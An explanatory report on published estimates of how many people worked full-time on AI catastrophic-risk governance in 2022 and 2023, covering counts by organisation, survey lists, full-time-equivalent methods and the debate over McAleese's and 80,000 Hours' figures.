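# How many people worked on AI catastrophic-risk governance in 2022 and 2023

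## What was counted and why it mattered

Published estimates of how many people worked full-time on governing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022 range from roughly 50 to 150, and the usual figure is about 100. All are rough because they were based on staff pages, a public database and the estimators' own judgement of whose job counted.

AI governance is work on the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, in companies as well as in governments. It is separate from technical AI safety, which is research on making the systems themselves safe. An early research agenda for the field, from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford, listed the risks of lost jobs, inequality, stronger totalitarian states, strategic instability and a race between developers that sacrifices safety.

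Privacy and compliance staff use "AI governance" to mean keeping their employer's own use of AI within the law and company rules. According to survey data in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2023), AI governance rose from ninth among privacy teams' strategic priorities in 2022 to second in 2023. The estimates of 50 to 150 people exclude these staff.

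Catastrophic-risk work differs from the rest of AI governance in the size of the harm that people are trying to prevent, which can be as great as human extinction. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser explained that the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, focused on "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software need not be very intelligent. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a set of narrow systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an unintended war. Relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus, which Muehlhauser thought understandable because the issues are speculative and lie beyond most institutions' planning horizon.

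The boundary of the field is less obvious. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that seemed likely to reduce catastrophic risk, whatever the people doing it believed. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) instead defines the field by motive, as the part of AI governance that people do out of concern for AI's effects on the very long-term future. "Longtermist AI governance" was a common name for the field before 2023. Under Clarke's definition, an analyst who maps the semiconductor supply chain but has never thought about extinction does not count, even though Muehlhauser lists research of this sort among the work he found helpful.

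### The kinds of work

Clarke orders the work from foundational to applied. At the foundational end, strategy researchers try to work out which high-level goals would make a good outcome more likely. This includes forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, because the date changes what is worth doing. For example, slowly growing a large field of experts makes less sense if little time is left. Tactics researchers look for plans to achieve a given goal. If the goal is to stop developers cutting corners to stay ahead of their rivals, one plan is a set of practices that let outsiders verify developers' claims about their own systems.

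Policy development turns a plan into something an official could act on. A white paper on how governments could monitor AI development is one example. *Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023) describes a finished proposal as one that names the office that should act, the legal authority it would use, the regulation with its technical details, and the things that could go wrong. Advocates then take the proposal to people with the power to adopt it, and have to judge whom to ask and when. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for governments to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

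Implementation falls to civil servants and to staff inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes company policy teams that build support for good practice, for example by getting outside evaluators to search a model for dangerous behaviour. This work can determine whether a policy has any effect because, as Clarke points out, one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless.

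Field-building, which falls outside this line, means bringing in new people and making existing ones more effective. For example, Open Philanthropy ran a technology policy fellowship open to people who knew little about the policy process.

A strict count of "researchers" includes people working on strategy research, tactics research and a good part of policy development. It leaves out advocates, civil servants, company staff who put policies into practice, and people who run fellowships. Some counts include grantmakers and others do not. The kinds of jobs in the field were also changing. 80,000 Hours treated third-party auditing as a separate category by September 2023, but Clarke's January 2022 overview did not include it. Early in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before their release.

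### The main employers in 2022

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Its staff do research, train new researchers and advise governments. *Response to the OSTP Request for Information* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), for example, was addressed to the White House's science office. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, mostly did tactics research, policy development and advocacy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and Rethink Priorities is a research nonprofit with a team for AI governance and strategy. Open Philanthropy funded GovAI and CSET, and employed grantmakers who also did some strategy research. OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading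 AI developers, had their own policy and governance staff.

Adding up these employers' staff lists would greatly overstate the number. A commenter on Clarke's overview noted that very few people at CSET approached AI from a longtermist point of view. A larger minority did at DeepMind and OpenAI, and most or all staff did at the Future of Humanity Institute and on Open Philanthropy's AI team.

### Full-time equivalents and confidence intervals

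When only some of an organization's work concerns catastrophic AI risk, one way to count its staff is in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. Suppose a think tank employs ten people. Two spend all their time on catastrophic AI risk, four spend half their time on it, and the other four work on something else. The think tank has 10 employees, 6 people who do some relevant work, and 2 + (4 × 0.5) = 4 FTE. Anyone comparing two estimates has to know which of these numbers each estimate was meant to measure.

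An FTE count depends on which work is considered relevant. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) included only direct work on the problem. It excluded people still training for such jobs and people working on related problems, such as great power conflict, even where their success might make an AI catastrophe less likely. It treated complementary roles separately.

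Most of the careful estimates come with a range, often a 90% confidence interval, which here means the estimator thinks there is a 90% chance that the range contains the true number. This is a statement of belief, unlike a confidence interval in textbook statistics, which describes how a method would perform over repeated samples. Nobody drew a sample of AI governance staff. 80,000 Hours put the total for all AI risk work, technical and governance together, at 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. That leaves a 10% chance that the true figure was outside the interval, for example 180 or 1,100. The range extends much further above 400 than below it, which is normal when an estimate is likely to be wrong by a multiple, such as half or double, rather than by a fixed number of people.

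The 80,000 Hours interval is wide partly because data were missing, and partly because it covers doubt about whether "working directly on the problem" was defined correctly. Two people with the same complete and accurate staff list could still reach different totals.

### Why anyone counted

The main motive was an argument about where one more person does the most good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks that good into three factors that multiply together:

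good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra person)

The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness, and the size of the workforce helps determine neglectedness. A person who joins a field of 100 raises the total effort by 1%, compared with 0.01% for a person who joins a field of 10,000. If each doubling of effort solves the same amount of the problem, which 80,000 Hours considers the most plausible pattern, then the newcomer to the smaller field does about 100 times as much good, other things being equal. The reasoning behind this pattern is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares this to picking the low-hanging fruit.

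A rough number is enough for this argument. The framework's scoring table gives a problem 8 points for neglectedness if 100 people work on it full-time and 6 points if 1,000 do, so a tenfold difference is worth 2 points. On that scale, 55 people would score about 8.5 and 150 about 7.6, so the whole range of published estimates for AI governance changes the score by less than one point. When 80,000 Hours revised its own total up from 300, it similarly judged that the change was proportionally large but that the field was highly neglected either way.

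The inference that one more person would add a lot because few people work on the problem is less reliable than the count, partly because the number can be small as a result of the definition used. The framework comes with a warning that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by defining it differently, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Counting only people with longtermist motives makes the workforce smaller while the risk stays the same, and it ignores useful work by everyone else.

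80,000 Hours allows that returns can increase when fewer than 100 people work on an issue, and AI governance was about that size in 2022. If so, a single newcomer might achieve little alone, and the case would be for bringing in many people together. *Against neglectedness*, an essay from the effective altruism community, objects that the rule of diminishing returns fails where progress yields little until all the pieces come together at the end. The critique is general, but it often applies to policy work, because a carefully researched proposal prevents no catastrophe until somebody adopts it.

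Muehlhauser was unsure whether some of the field's possible goals would help or do harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Adding people to the field is much less useful when nobody knows which goals would help, which is why much of Open Philanthropy's early funding went to research and to building the field.

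The number also mattered for a practical reason, because somebody would have to advise governments once they became interested. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) described a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He guessed that it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, and suggested that people use the time before it to gain credibility and experience. The first bottleneck he named was that very few people in the world were sympathetic to longtermism, and even fewer had the skills and experience for AI governance.

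Political attention came early. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, recalls that policy organisations worried about advanced AI saw an opportunity to influence policy and worked hard to use it. When Clarke interviewed a small number of people hiring in the field for the 2023 study, all of their organisations wanted staff for policy development. Opportunities to get useful policies adopted were becoming more frequent, and few candidates could both judge whether a policy was good on balance and explain in detail how a particular office would carry it out.

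The number of people ready to advise a government was smaller than any of the headcounts. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, someone who asked people in AI governance recounts that the vast majority had never talked to congressional staffers. This describes one person's circle and is not a survey, but it is consistent with a field that had put most of its effort into research.

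The 2022 estimates, including the one 80,000 Hours published on 19 December, describe the workforce before the attention that followed ChatGPT's release had led to new jobs.

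## Counts of people by their motives and knowledge

The earliest 2022 estimate comes from *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, published on 18 January, in which Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term impacts. Clarke gave no method or range, did not say whether part-timers counted, and did not break the number down by kind of work. In a comment under the overview, Clarke wrote that a sense of how much effort was going into each kind of work would have improved it, but that there had been no time to add one.

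The figure of 60 people is plausible but may be low. Clarke named ten organisations where some people did strategy research, and an average of six at each would already make 60. That total would not include the independent academics, advocates, civil servants and fellowship organisers whom the definition also covers. Clarke was also sure that the lists of organisations had missed some important groups.

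Nobody can check the guess against staff pages, because they list job titles, not motives. The commenter who noted that few of CSET's staff were longtermists said the same of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. Leaving out both organisations would miss the few people who belonged in the count. Only their colleagues would know who they were, so an insider's guess may be about as good as a count by motive can get.

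### The pool of longtermists

In 2021, in a footnote to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser had estimated how many people in the world shared this motive at all. Muehlhauser started from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. It had about 6,500 active members, and 40% of those who answered its 2019 survey named the long-term future as their top cause:

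6,500 × 0.40 = 2,600 people

Muehlhauser gave no figure more precise than "a few thousand" for the number of people who would call themselves primarily longtermist, and compared this with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States.

The figure of 6,500 comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* and is itself a rough estimate. David Moss, who wrote the analysis, first estimated what share of the community had answered the survey. Several comparisons pointed to about 40%. For example, 613 respondents said they were members of the community's online forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts, and 11 of 28 people in a chat workspace shared by three of the movement's organisations said they had taken the survey. Moss then divided the 926 respondents who had rated their own engagement 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5 by 0.4, which gave 2,315 highly engaged people.

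Most of the 6,500 are at level 3, meaning they have followed several articles, podcasts or events and sometimes consider the movement's principles when they make decisions. Moss had no good measure of how many of them had answered the survey. The estimate for levels 3 to 5 is 4,758 people if 30% had answered and 9,645 if only 10% had, and the published 90% confidence interval is 4,700 to 10,000. Applying Muehlhauser's 40% to that interval gives roughly 1,900 to 4,000 longtermists, without accounting for uncertainty in the 40% itself. The 40% would be too high for the whole community if people who skipped the survey cared less about the long-term future than those who took it. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out anyone who shares the motive but has no connection to the movement.

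The pool was probably growing. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) put the number of active members at 7,400 after growth of about 14% in 2020, although it allowed a reasonable chance of no growth that year. Applying the same 40% share gives about 3,000 longtermists. The article also gives a figure of 2,600 "committed" members, but this counts highly engaged people whatever cause they favour, so it matches Muehlhauser's product only by coincidence.

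Clarke's 60 would be a little over 2% of a pool of 2,600. One reason the share is so small is that few longtermists had the skills for governance work, as Muehlhauser complained. Rethink Charity, which ran the 2019 survey, asked people in which areas they had at least three years of work or graduate study. Of the 1,206 who answered, 118 (10%) chose government and policy. If the same proportion held among 2,600 longtermists, about 250 would have had such a background. That figure would cover all areas of policy and include doctoral students.

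The evidence for a shortage was mixed, though. The movement's leaders most often named government and policy as the talent it would need most over the next five years. Yet this background was more common among people who hoped to work at one of its organisations than among those who already did, and Rethink Charity thought this might point to an oversupply of such candidates. The shortage and the oversupply could both exist if the leaders mainly wanted people inside governments. Many members were also still preparing for later work. According to 80,000 Hours, about twice as many people in the 2020 survey put building up their careers first as put immediate impact first.

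### The claim that 450 members worked on AI safety

One estimate for AI safety as a whole is much larger. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists an earlier estimate that effective altruism had about 2,000 highly engaged members in 2021, 450 of whom worked on AI safety.

The closest match is a table in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which lists 430 of 2,357 people as working on AI. If the claim comes from this table, its date is wrong. The table describes 2019 because the 2020 survey did not ask what people were working on.

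The calculation behind the 430 also mixes two groups. AI accounted for 18% of the answers from people at engagement level 5, and 80,000 Hours applied this to a total of about 2,300 people. In October 2021 it noted in a correction that this total covered levels 4 and 5 together. Rethink Priorities had estimated only 1,140 people at level 5, and 18% of that is about 205. The error may matter less than this suggests, because 80,000 Hours also found that the answers from level 4 were very similar. In that case, a little over 400 is about right for the two levels combined.

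The 18% is AI's share of all the answers rather than its share of respondents, because respondents could name several areas and 80,000 Hours scaled the answers to add up to 100%. The share of people who named AI was probably higher. For example, if 100 people each named two areas and 36 of them named AI, AI would get 36 of 200 answers, or 18%, although 36% of the people said they worked on it. Many of the people who named AI would have been dividing their time, and some were students, since Rethink Charity describes these as areas people were "researching/studying/working on".

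The claim could also be a garbled version of another result from the same survey. Of the roughly 2,100 people who answered a question about their level of engagement, 456 chose the highest level. Those numbers are closer to "450 of about 2,000" than the ones in the table, but the question was not about AI.

The survey suggests only that a few hundred highly engaged members were doing something related to AI in 2019. It did not separate governance from technical research, so it cannot be used to test Clarke's figure of 60.

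### Whom the surveyors invited

Several groups of researchers have compiled lists of people who know about AI risk to survey their opinions. The length of such a list, called a sampling frame, is not necessarily the size of the field.

In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety, asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely an existential catastrophe was. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) collected views on what the field should try to achieve. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked experts which practices leading AI companies should adopt. The organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, an effective altruism event, wanted to know what kinds of talent and infrastructure AI safety lacked.

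| Survey | Date | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk survey | May 2021 | about 117 | 44 | 38% |
| MichaelA and MaxRa | October–November 2022 | 229 | 107 | 47% |
| Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% |
| Meta Coordination Forum | 2023 | 54 | 19 | 35% |

The lists differ in length because the surveyors wanted to reach different people, so these numbers don't measure the size of the field. If they were headcounts, they would mean that the field doubled by late 2022 and then lost three quarters of its people within about a year, just as governments were becoming interested in it. The response rates don't measure the field's size either, since they only show how willing the people on each list were to answer.

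The list of 229 comes closest to the governance field. MichaelA and MaxRa ran the survey for Rethink Priorities, and Open Philanthropy commissioned it to learn which goals were worth pursuing. Respondents judged 53 possible goals for AI governance and described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of transformative AI. Anyone with informed opinions was useful for this purpose, and the surveyors invited people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance. That description fits grantmakers who fund such work, technical researchers who follow the policy debate, and academics who spend one day a week on AI governance.

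The list therefore probably includes many people whose main job was something else. It could also have missed people who did the work full-time, so 229 is not a strict upper bound on their number. For example, the list would not have included a civil servant who worked full-time on AI risk but had no contact with Rethink Priorities, or an analyst who worked on catastrophic risk for reasons unrelated to longtermism.

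If Clarke's estimate of 60 was right and all 60 people were on the list, they made up about a quarter of it. A workforce of 150 would have made up about two thirds. Both shares are plausible, so the list does not help much in choosing between the published estimates. It is evidence against much higher numbers, at least for people with longtermist motives. Rethink Priorities worked in the field and Open Philanthropy funded much of it, so they are unlikely to have overlooked several hundred people working in it full-time.

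Schuett and colleagues sought a narrower group. They chose relevant sectors, then organisations in each sector, then experts in each organisation, and finally added individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by people's publications and roles, and also considered who was likely to be available. This favours senior people, and they suggested that later surveys might include more junior ones, whom a headcount would also have to include. They thought that they had probably missed some leading experts and favoured people they knew. The survey covered safety as well as governance, and 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies, so the 92 people on their list are not all governance staff. They say the list covers a large number of the leading experts in a relatively small field, which sounds right but doesn't give a total for the field.

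The list of about 117 is the least useful for governance. It covered MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at five other organisations: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical research group at Berkeley. Representatives at those five forwarded the survey to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past, so former researchers were eligible. The list did not cover CSET or CSER.

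Another survey on the same subject, from around the same time, shows how much the results depend on which organisations are surveyed. It left out OpenAI and DeepMind but included CSET, CSER and several smaller groups, and 75 people replied. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 respondents who gave an affiliation in the first survey and 1 of the 43 who did in the other.

Sampling frames could give a real estimate of size if someone compared the names on them. Ecologists do something similar when they estimate a population of animals by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a later catch. For two lists drawn independently from the same population, the formula is:

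estimated size = (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ number of names on both

If two such lists of 229 and 92 people had 70 names in common, a hypothetical figure, the estimated population would be about 300. The real lists do not meet the conditions for this estimate because they cover different populations and the people who compiled them moved in the same circles, so well-known researchers were likely to be on both. That would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, and it would mostly miss people whom none of the surveyors knew.

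## Stephen McAleese's count by organisation, September 2022

In late September 2022 McAleese listed the organisations that worked on AI safety, estimated how many people at each did this work, and added up the results. The non-technical total is 86, which McAleese rounded to 100. Clarke's earlier guess of 60 came without any working, but McAleese published the estimate for each organisation. This let readers dispute individual numbers, and within a few days their comments had led to changes in most of them.

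### How the count worked

McAleese counted work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, measured in full-time equivalents. The count excludes work on nearer problems, such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. One table covers technical research, and the other covers governance and policy research along with "meta-level" work, which is about the field itself, such as this count. McAleese used "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, including engineers and analysts.

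McAleese considered an organisation's own web page listing its researchers the most reliable source, followed by asking people who worked there, then publications, and finally LinkedIn, which gives a rough number of employees. To count from publications, he collected the DeepMind papers tagged as safety research and counted the different authors. For OpenAI, he first had to sort the papers by hand.

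These sources suit technical research better than governance. Counting authors can miss a company's policy team, which may publish very little. A think tank's staff page lists names and job titles, but the estimator still has to guess how much of their time each person spends on catastrophic risk from AI.

Each row has a best estimate, a 95% confidence interval, and a grade for how much information went into the estimate and how much McAleese trusted it.

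The table includes some organisations not mentioned in the earlier estimates. Epoch AI and AI Impacts study how AI is progressing and when it might become transformative. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is a research centre at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from technology. The Center on Long-Term Risk works to prevent suffering on a very large scale.

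| Organisation | Confidence | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Medium | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Epoch AI | High | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| GovAI | High | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Leverhulme Centre | Medium | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Low | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| DeepMind | Low | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| CSER | Medium | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Future of Life Institute | Medium | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | High | 5 | 5 | 10 |
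| Open Philanthropy | Medium | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| AI Impacts | High | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities | High | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Other | Low | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | **Medium** | **41** | **86** | **203** |

The technical table adds up to 277, which with the 86 non-technical researchers makes 363 people. McAleese rounded these totals to 300 technical researchers, 100 non-technical researchers and 400 in all. Rounding 86 up to 100 adds 16%, and the only support for the increase is a remark that the list had probably missed some organisations. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, reclassified a few organisations for 80,000 Hours and got 81 instead of 86.

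Quoting "about 100" from this post is ambiguous, because its conclusion also gives 100 as a conservative order of magnitude for all full-time AI safety researchers, including technical ones. That second use is odd given the post's total of 400.

McAleese said the technical figure was the more accurate of the two, because technical research is more clearly defined and because it had received more of the effort. The confidence grades support this. The three rows graded "Low" in the non-technical table have 30 of its 86 people (35%). The only such row in the technical table, Anthropic, has 15 of 277 (5%).

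### The "Other" row

People outside the 12 named organisations are the hardest to count this way because they have no shared staff page. McAleese searched Google Scholar, where academics can tag their profiles with their fields, and found about 45 profiles tagged "AI governance". About 8 of these people did not work at an organisation already on the list, and McAleese rounded this up to 10 in the table.

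A tag is weak evidence of what someone mainly works on. The person using it may be a law professor who writes one article a year on AI, or someone who studies how companies comply with data protection rules. The search also finds only people who publish and have made a profile, so it provides almost no information about advocates or officials.

The same 45 profiles allow a rough check on the list's coverage, similar to mark-recapture estimates in ecology. If the other 37 people all worked at listed organisations, the list covered 37 ÷ 45, or 82%, of the people with this tag. The 12 named rows contain 76 people, so the total would be 76 ÷ 0.82, or about 92, which is only 6 more than the count of 86. That would put 16 people outside the list instead of 10, well within the row's range of 5 to 30. This estimate assumes that people at the listed organisations were as likely as everyone else to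 have a tagged profile.

### The range of 41 to 203

McAleese added up the 13 low ends to get the low end of the total, and the 13 high ends to get the high end. That is correct only if all 13 estimates are off in the same direction. With a 95% interval and equal tails, there is a 1 in 40 chance that an organisation's true number is below its low end. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening for all 13 is practically zero. In most cases an overestimate for one organisation would offset an underestimate for another, so the range for the total should be narrower.

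The usual way to combine independent errors is to square each row's distance from its estimate to the end of its range, add the squares, and take the square root. In the order of the table, the distances down to the low ends give:

5² + 2² + 5² + 1² + 9² + 9² + 1² + 1² + 0² + 3² + 1² + 3² + 5² = 263

√263 ≈ 16, and 86 − 16 = 70

The distances up to the high ends give:

30² + 6² + 5² + 6² + 10² + 10² + 4² + 2² + 5² + 10² + 7² + 2² + 20² = 1,795

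√1,795 ≈ 42, and 86 + 42 = 128

So the range would be roughly 70 to 128, a little over a third as wide as the published one. CSET alone accounts for half of the upper sum because its high end of 40 is far above its estimate of 10. If CSET's high end were 15, the top of the range would fall from 128 to 116.

This calculation is approximate because the rule works best for symmetrical ranges, and most of these extend further up than down. If CSET might have had 40 relevant people but could hardly have had fewer than 5, the average of the possibilities is more than 10. The middle of the range for the total is therefore probably somewhat above 86.

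A bigger problem is that the errors are not fully independent. One person made all the estimates using one idea of who counts, and someone with a stricter idea would lower many rows together. Suppose the correlation between the errors in any two rows is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The individual distances add up to 45 below the estimates and 117 above them, so the sums become:

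0.7 × 263 + 0.3 × 45² ≈ 792, whose square root is about 28

0.7 × 1,795 + 0.3 × 117² ≈ 5,363, whose square root is about 73

If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the range is 58 to 159. Even a modest correlation therefore widens the range a lot. The published range corresponds to the extreme case, a correlation of 1.

### The case for 55

On 29 September, when the non-technical total was 93, a commenter called Mauricio argued that about 55 was closer to the truth. Mauricio thought that only a few of CSET's researchers should count, because CSET did not focus on AI safety, and that the Leverhulme Centre and CSER had at most a few relevant researchers between them, though the table listed 15. Mauricio also thought that the table's count for the Future of Life Institute was too high, and that Epoch AI had about 3 full-time equivalents instead of 10.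 The table listed 10 and 5 people for the Stanford and Berkeley Existential Risk Initiatives, SERI and BERI, but Mauricio believed that neither had any full-time non-technical researchers. GoodAI, also listed at 10, had published a research plan that did not mention policy or governance.

Together these cuts brought the total down to about 42. Mauricio then added two organisations that the table had left out, Rethink Priorities with 8 people and Open Philanthropy with perhaps 5:

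42 + 8 + 5 = 55

McAleese first replied that Mauricio's estimate seemed more accurate, then went through the rows again and ended up at 86. The replies record each change:

| Row | First version | Final version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | 10 | removed | −10 |
| BERI | 5 | removed | −5 |
| GoodAI | 10 | moved to the technical table | −10 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 10 | 4 | −6 |
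| CSER | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| DeepMind | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Rethink Priorities | not listed | 8 | +8 |
| Open Philanthropy | not listed | 5 | +5 |
| Other | not listed | 10 | +10 |

McAleese accepted most of Mauricio's corrections, but the total fell by only 7 because the cuts came to 40 and the new entries to 33. CSET, GovAI, the Center on Long-Term Risk and AI Impacts kept their original figures.

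McAleese lowered some estimates more than once. His first range for the Leverhulme Centre went up to 70. The centre's website listed 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, many of whom worked mainly elsewhere, and McAleese lowered the estimate to 5. Mauricio then pointed out that the centre's most relevant page named five people, that one of them was already in the table under CSER, and that another did not seem to work on safety. McAleese lowered the estimate again, to 4. At CSER, he found three full-time researchers and four affiliates, and eventually counted only the full-time researchers.

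McAleese raised his estimate for OpenAI after Zach Stein-Perlman commented that it had more than five non-technical people. McAleese also raised DeepMind's by the same amount, although nobody in the discussion had given a reason to. A year later, another commenter doubted that ten people at OpenAI worked entirely on long-term risks, and McAleese agreed that far more of its staff worked on near-term problems. Both estimates have a low end of 1, which suggests they are little more than guesses.

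The figure of 55 is not a direct rival to 86, because it came before the increases for OpenAI and DeepMind and before the "Other" row. Mauricio later suggested about 4 for "Other". Adding that and the two increases gives a figure on the same basis as the final table:

55 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 69

The two totals still differ by 17 people. About 7 of them are at CSET, a think tank, and 6 are in "Other", the row for people with no listed employer.

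### Checks against the organisations' own figures

McAleese kept his estimate for CSET at 10 because it seemed to have a core group of about five researchers and another 20 to 30 people around them. It had also published more than 20 pieces that year, about half of them related to AI governance. Mauricio replied that, according to a good source, well under 10 of its researchers focused on safety.

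CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021, so the figure of 10 is a guess that a fifth of them or fewer did relevant work. The topics CSET studied are more informative than its size. The work it highlighted to its supporters included studies of China's AI workforce, American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Chinese AI investment in Southeast Asia. All of this is AI governance in the ordinary sense, and some of it may help to prevent a catastrophe. But McAleese's definition requires that people do the work to reduce existential risk, and by that standard Mauricio's lower number looks better.

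The evidence suggests, however, that McAleese's count for Epoch AI was too low. The first version of the table gave 10 full-time equivalents. In the discussion, Mauricio had heard that the number was about 3 and Stein-Perlman thought it was at least 5, and McAleese settled on 4 with "High" confidence. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* gives a staff of 13 people, equal to 9 full-time equivalents, which is close to the original 10. The comparison is not exact, since the 9 may include support staff and people who joined after September. Epoch AI had only started in April 2022, so a count could go out of date within weeks.

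AI Impacts also has a "High" grade and a figure that is probably too low. Stein-Perlman, a research analyst AI Impacts hired that year and so in a good position to know, said it had exactly five non-technical people. McAleese found two researchers and two support staff on its website and left the count at 3. Stewart and Grace (2022) report that it grew from two to seven full-time staff during 2022. Excluding the director and the operations lead leaves five, one of whom it was still hiring in December. Asking an employee would have worked better here than reading the staff page, although McAleese ranked the two methods the other way round.

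It is less clear that all five should count as governance researchers. Stewart and Grace's list of the year's output includes an argument for taking efforts to slow down AI more seriously, but also a review of honeybees' cognitive abilities.

The number at the Future of Life Institute depends on who counts as a researcher. Mauricio saw about two researchers on its team page, while McAleese counted five people working on AI policy and governance before settling on 4. The institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists six policy staff: three policy researchers, two directors of policy and a representative to the European Union. They spent much of their time on advocacy, above all on the European Union's AI Act, where the institute pressed for rules on general-purpose systems. Counting only the researchers would give 3 and counting the whole governance workforce would give 6, which are the two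 ends of McAleese's range.

Rethink Priorities is the easiest organisation to count because Peter Wildeford, one of its leaders, wrote in a comment that its AI governance team had eight members. It remains unclear whether all eight worked full-time. Rethink Priorities (2022) expected to have 58 permanent staff by the end of 2022, most of whom worked on something other than AI. The first version of the table left the organisation out, and the range in each row does not account for missing organisations.

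The errors found in these checks partly cancel out. Using 9 for Epoch AI and 5 for AI Impacts would add 7 people to the total, and cutting CSET from 10 to 3, about the number Mauricio had in mind, would remove 7.

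## The 80,000 Hours estimate of December 2022

McAleese's table was one of three inputs to the most quoted figure. On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. About three quarters of the 400 did technical safety research. The rest did governance and strategy research or advocacy, which gives the usual figure of about 100 people in governance. Hilton made the estimate and explained it in a post in January 2023.

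### Who counted

Hilton included researchers, engineers and other staff, but only for the time they spent on work related to existential risks from AI. Time spent building AI systems that safety researchers find useful counted only if safety research was the systems' main purpose.

A lot of work on AI ethics and nearer-term safety might make a catastrophe less likely as a side effect. Hilton excluded this indirect work and said it made the estimate difficult. Direct and indirect work are especially hard to separate in governance, where one law can serve both purposes. For example, a requirement that companies let outsiders audit their models could help catch discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

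The earlier figure of 300 came from *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), an introduction to the problem for readers of 80,000 Hours. Replying to comments on it, Hilton said that he didn't count his time writing it, or the work of anyone else at 80,000 Hours, as direct work. He was less sure whether to count the operations staff of AI safety organisations, but thought such ambiguities mattered much less than errors in the data.

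### What AI Watch records

Much of that data came from AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice began building in October 2017. It has no firm criteria for inclusion. Rice looked for people who had published or posted original work on AI safety, such as a book, an academic paper, a blog post or a substantial comment on someone else's post. Rice also noted whose names came up often in discussions and who took part in relevant workshops.

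Some of Rice's choices make the lists too long for Hilton's purpose. When an organisation dealt with global catastrophic risks in general, Rice tried to list only the people there who worked on AI safety, but added the whole staff if that was impossible. Rice did the same for companies trying to build human-level AI. The database also includes office managers at AI safety organisations.

Other choices make the lists too short. Rice left out funders, expecting a separate website about donations to cover them, so Open Philanthropy's grantmakers may be missing. The database also lacked many individual researchers and interns.

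AI Watch may also count people who have left the field, because contributors copy positions from archived team pages, LinkedIn and blog posts, which often don't give start or end dates. Its instructions for contributors include a check for anyone listed with two current positions at the same organisation, since the older one often lacks an end date. This check misses people who have left the field but have only one position listed as current. Another check finds people entered twice under variants of their name, but it also works only within a single organisation. A researcher with posts at two institutions appears under both, so adding up the organisations' totals could count that person twice.

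To account for these problems, Hilton compared each organisation's total listed staff, the number listed for 2022 and the number of researchers, then estimated how many full-time equivalents worked directly on existential risk. He arrived at 151 people in governance and strategy, with a 90% confidence interval of 51 to 359, and 196 in technical safety.

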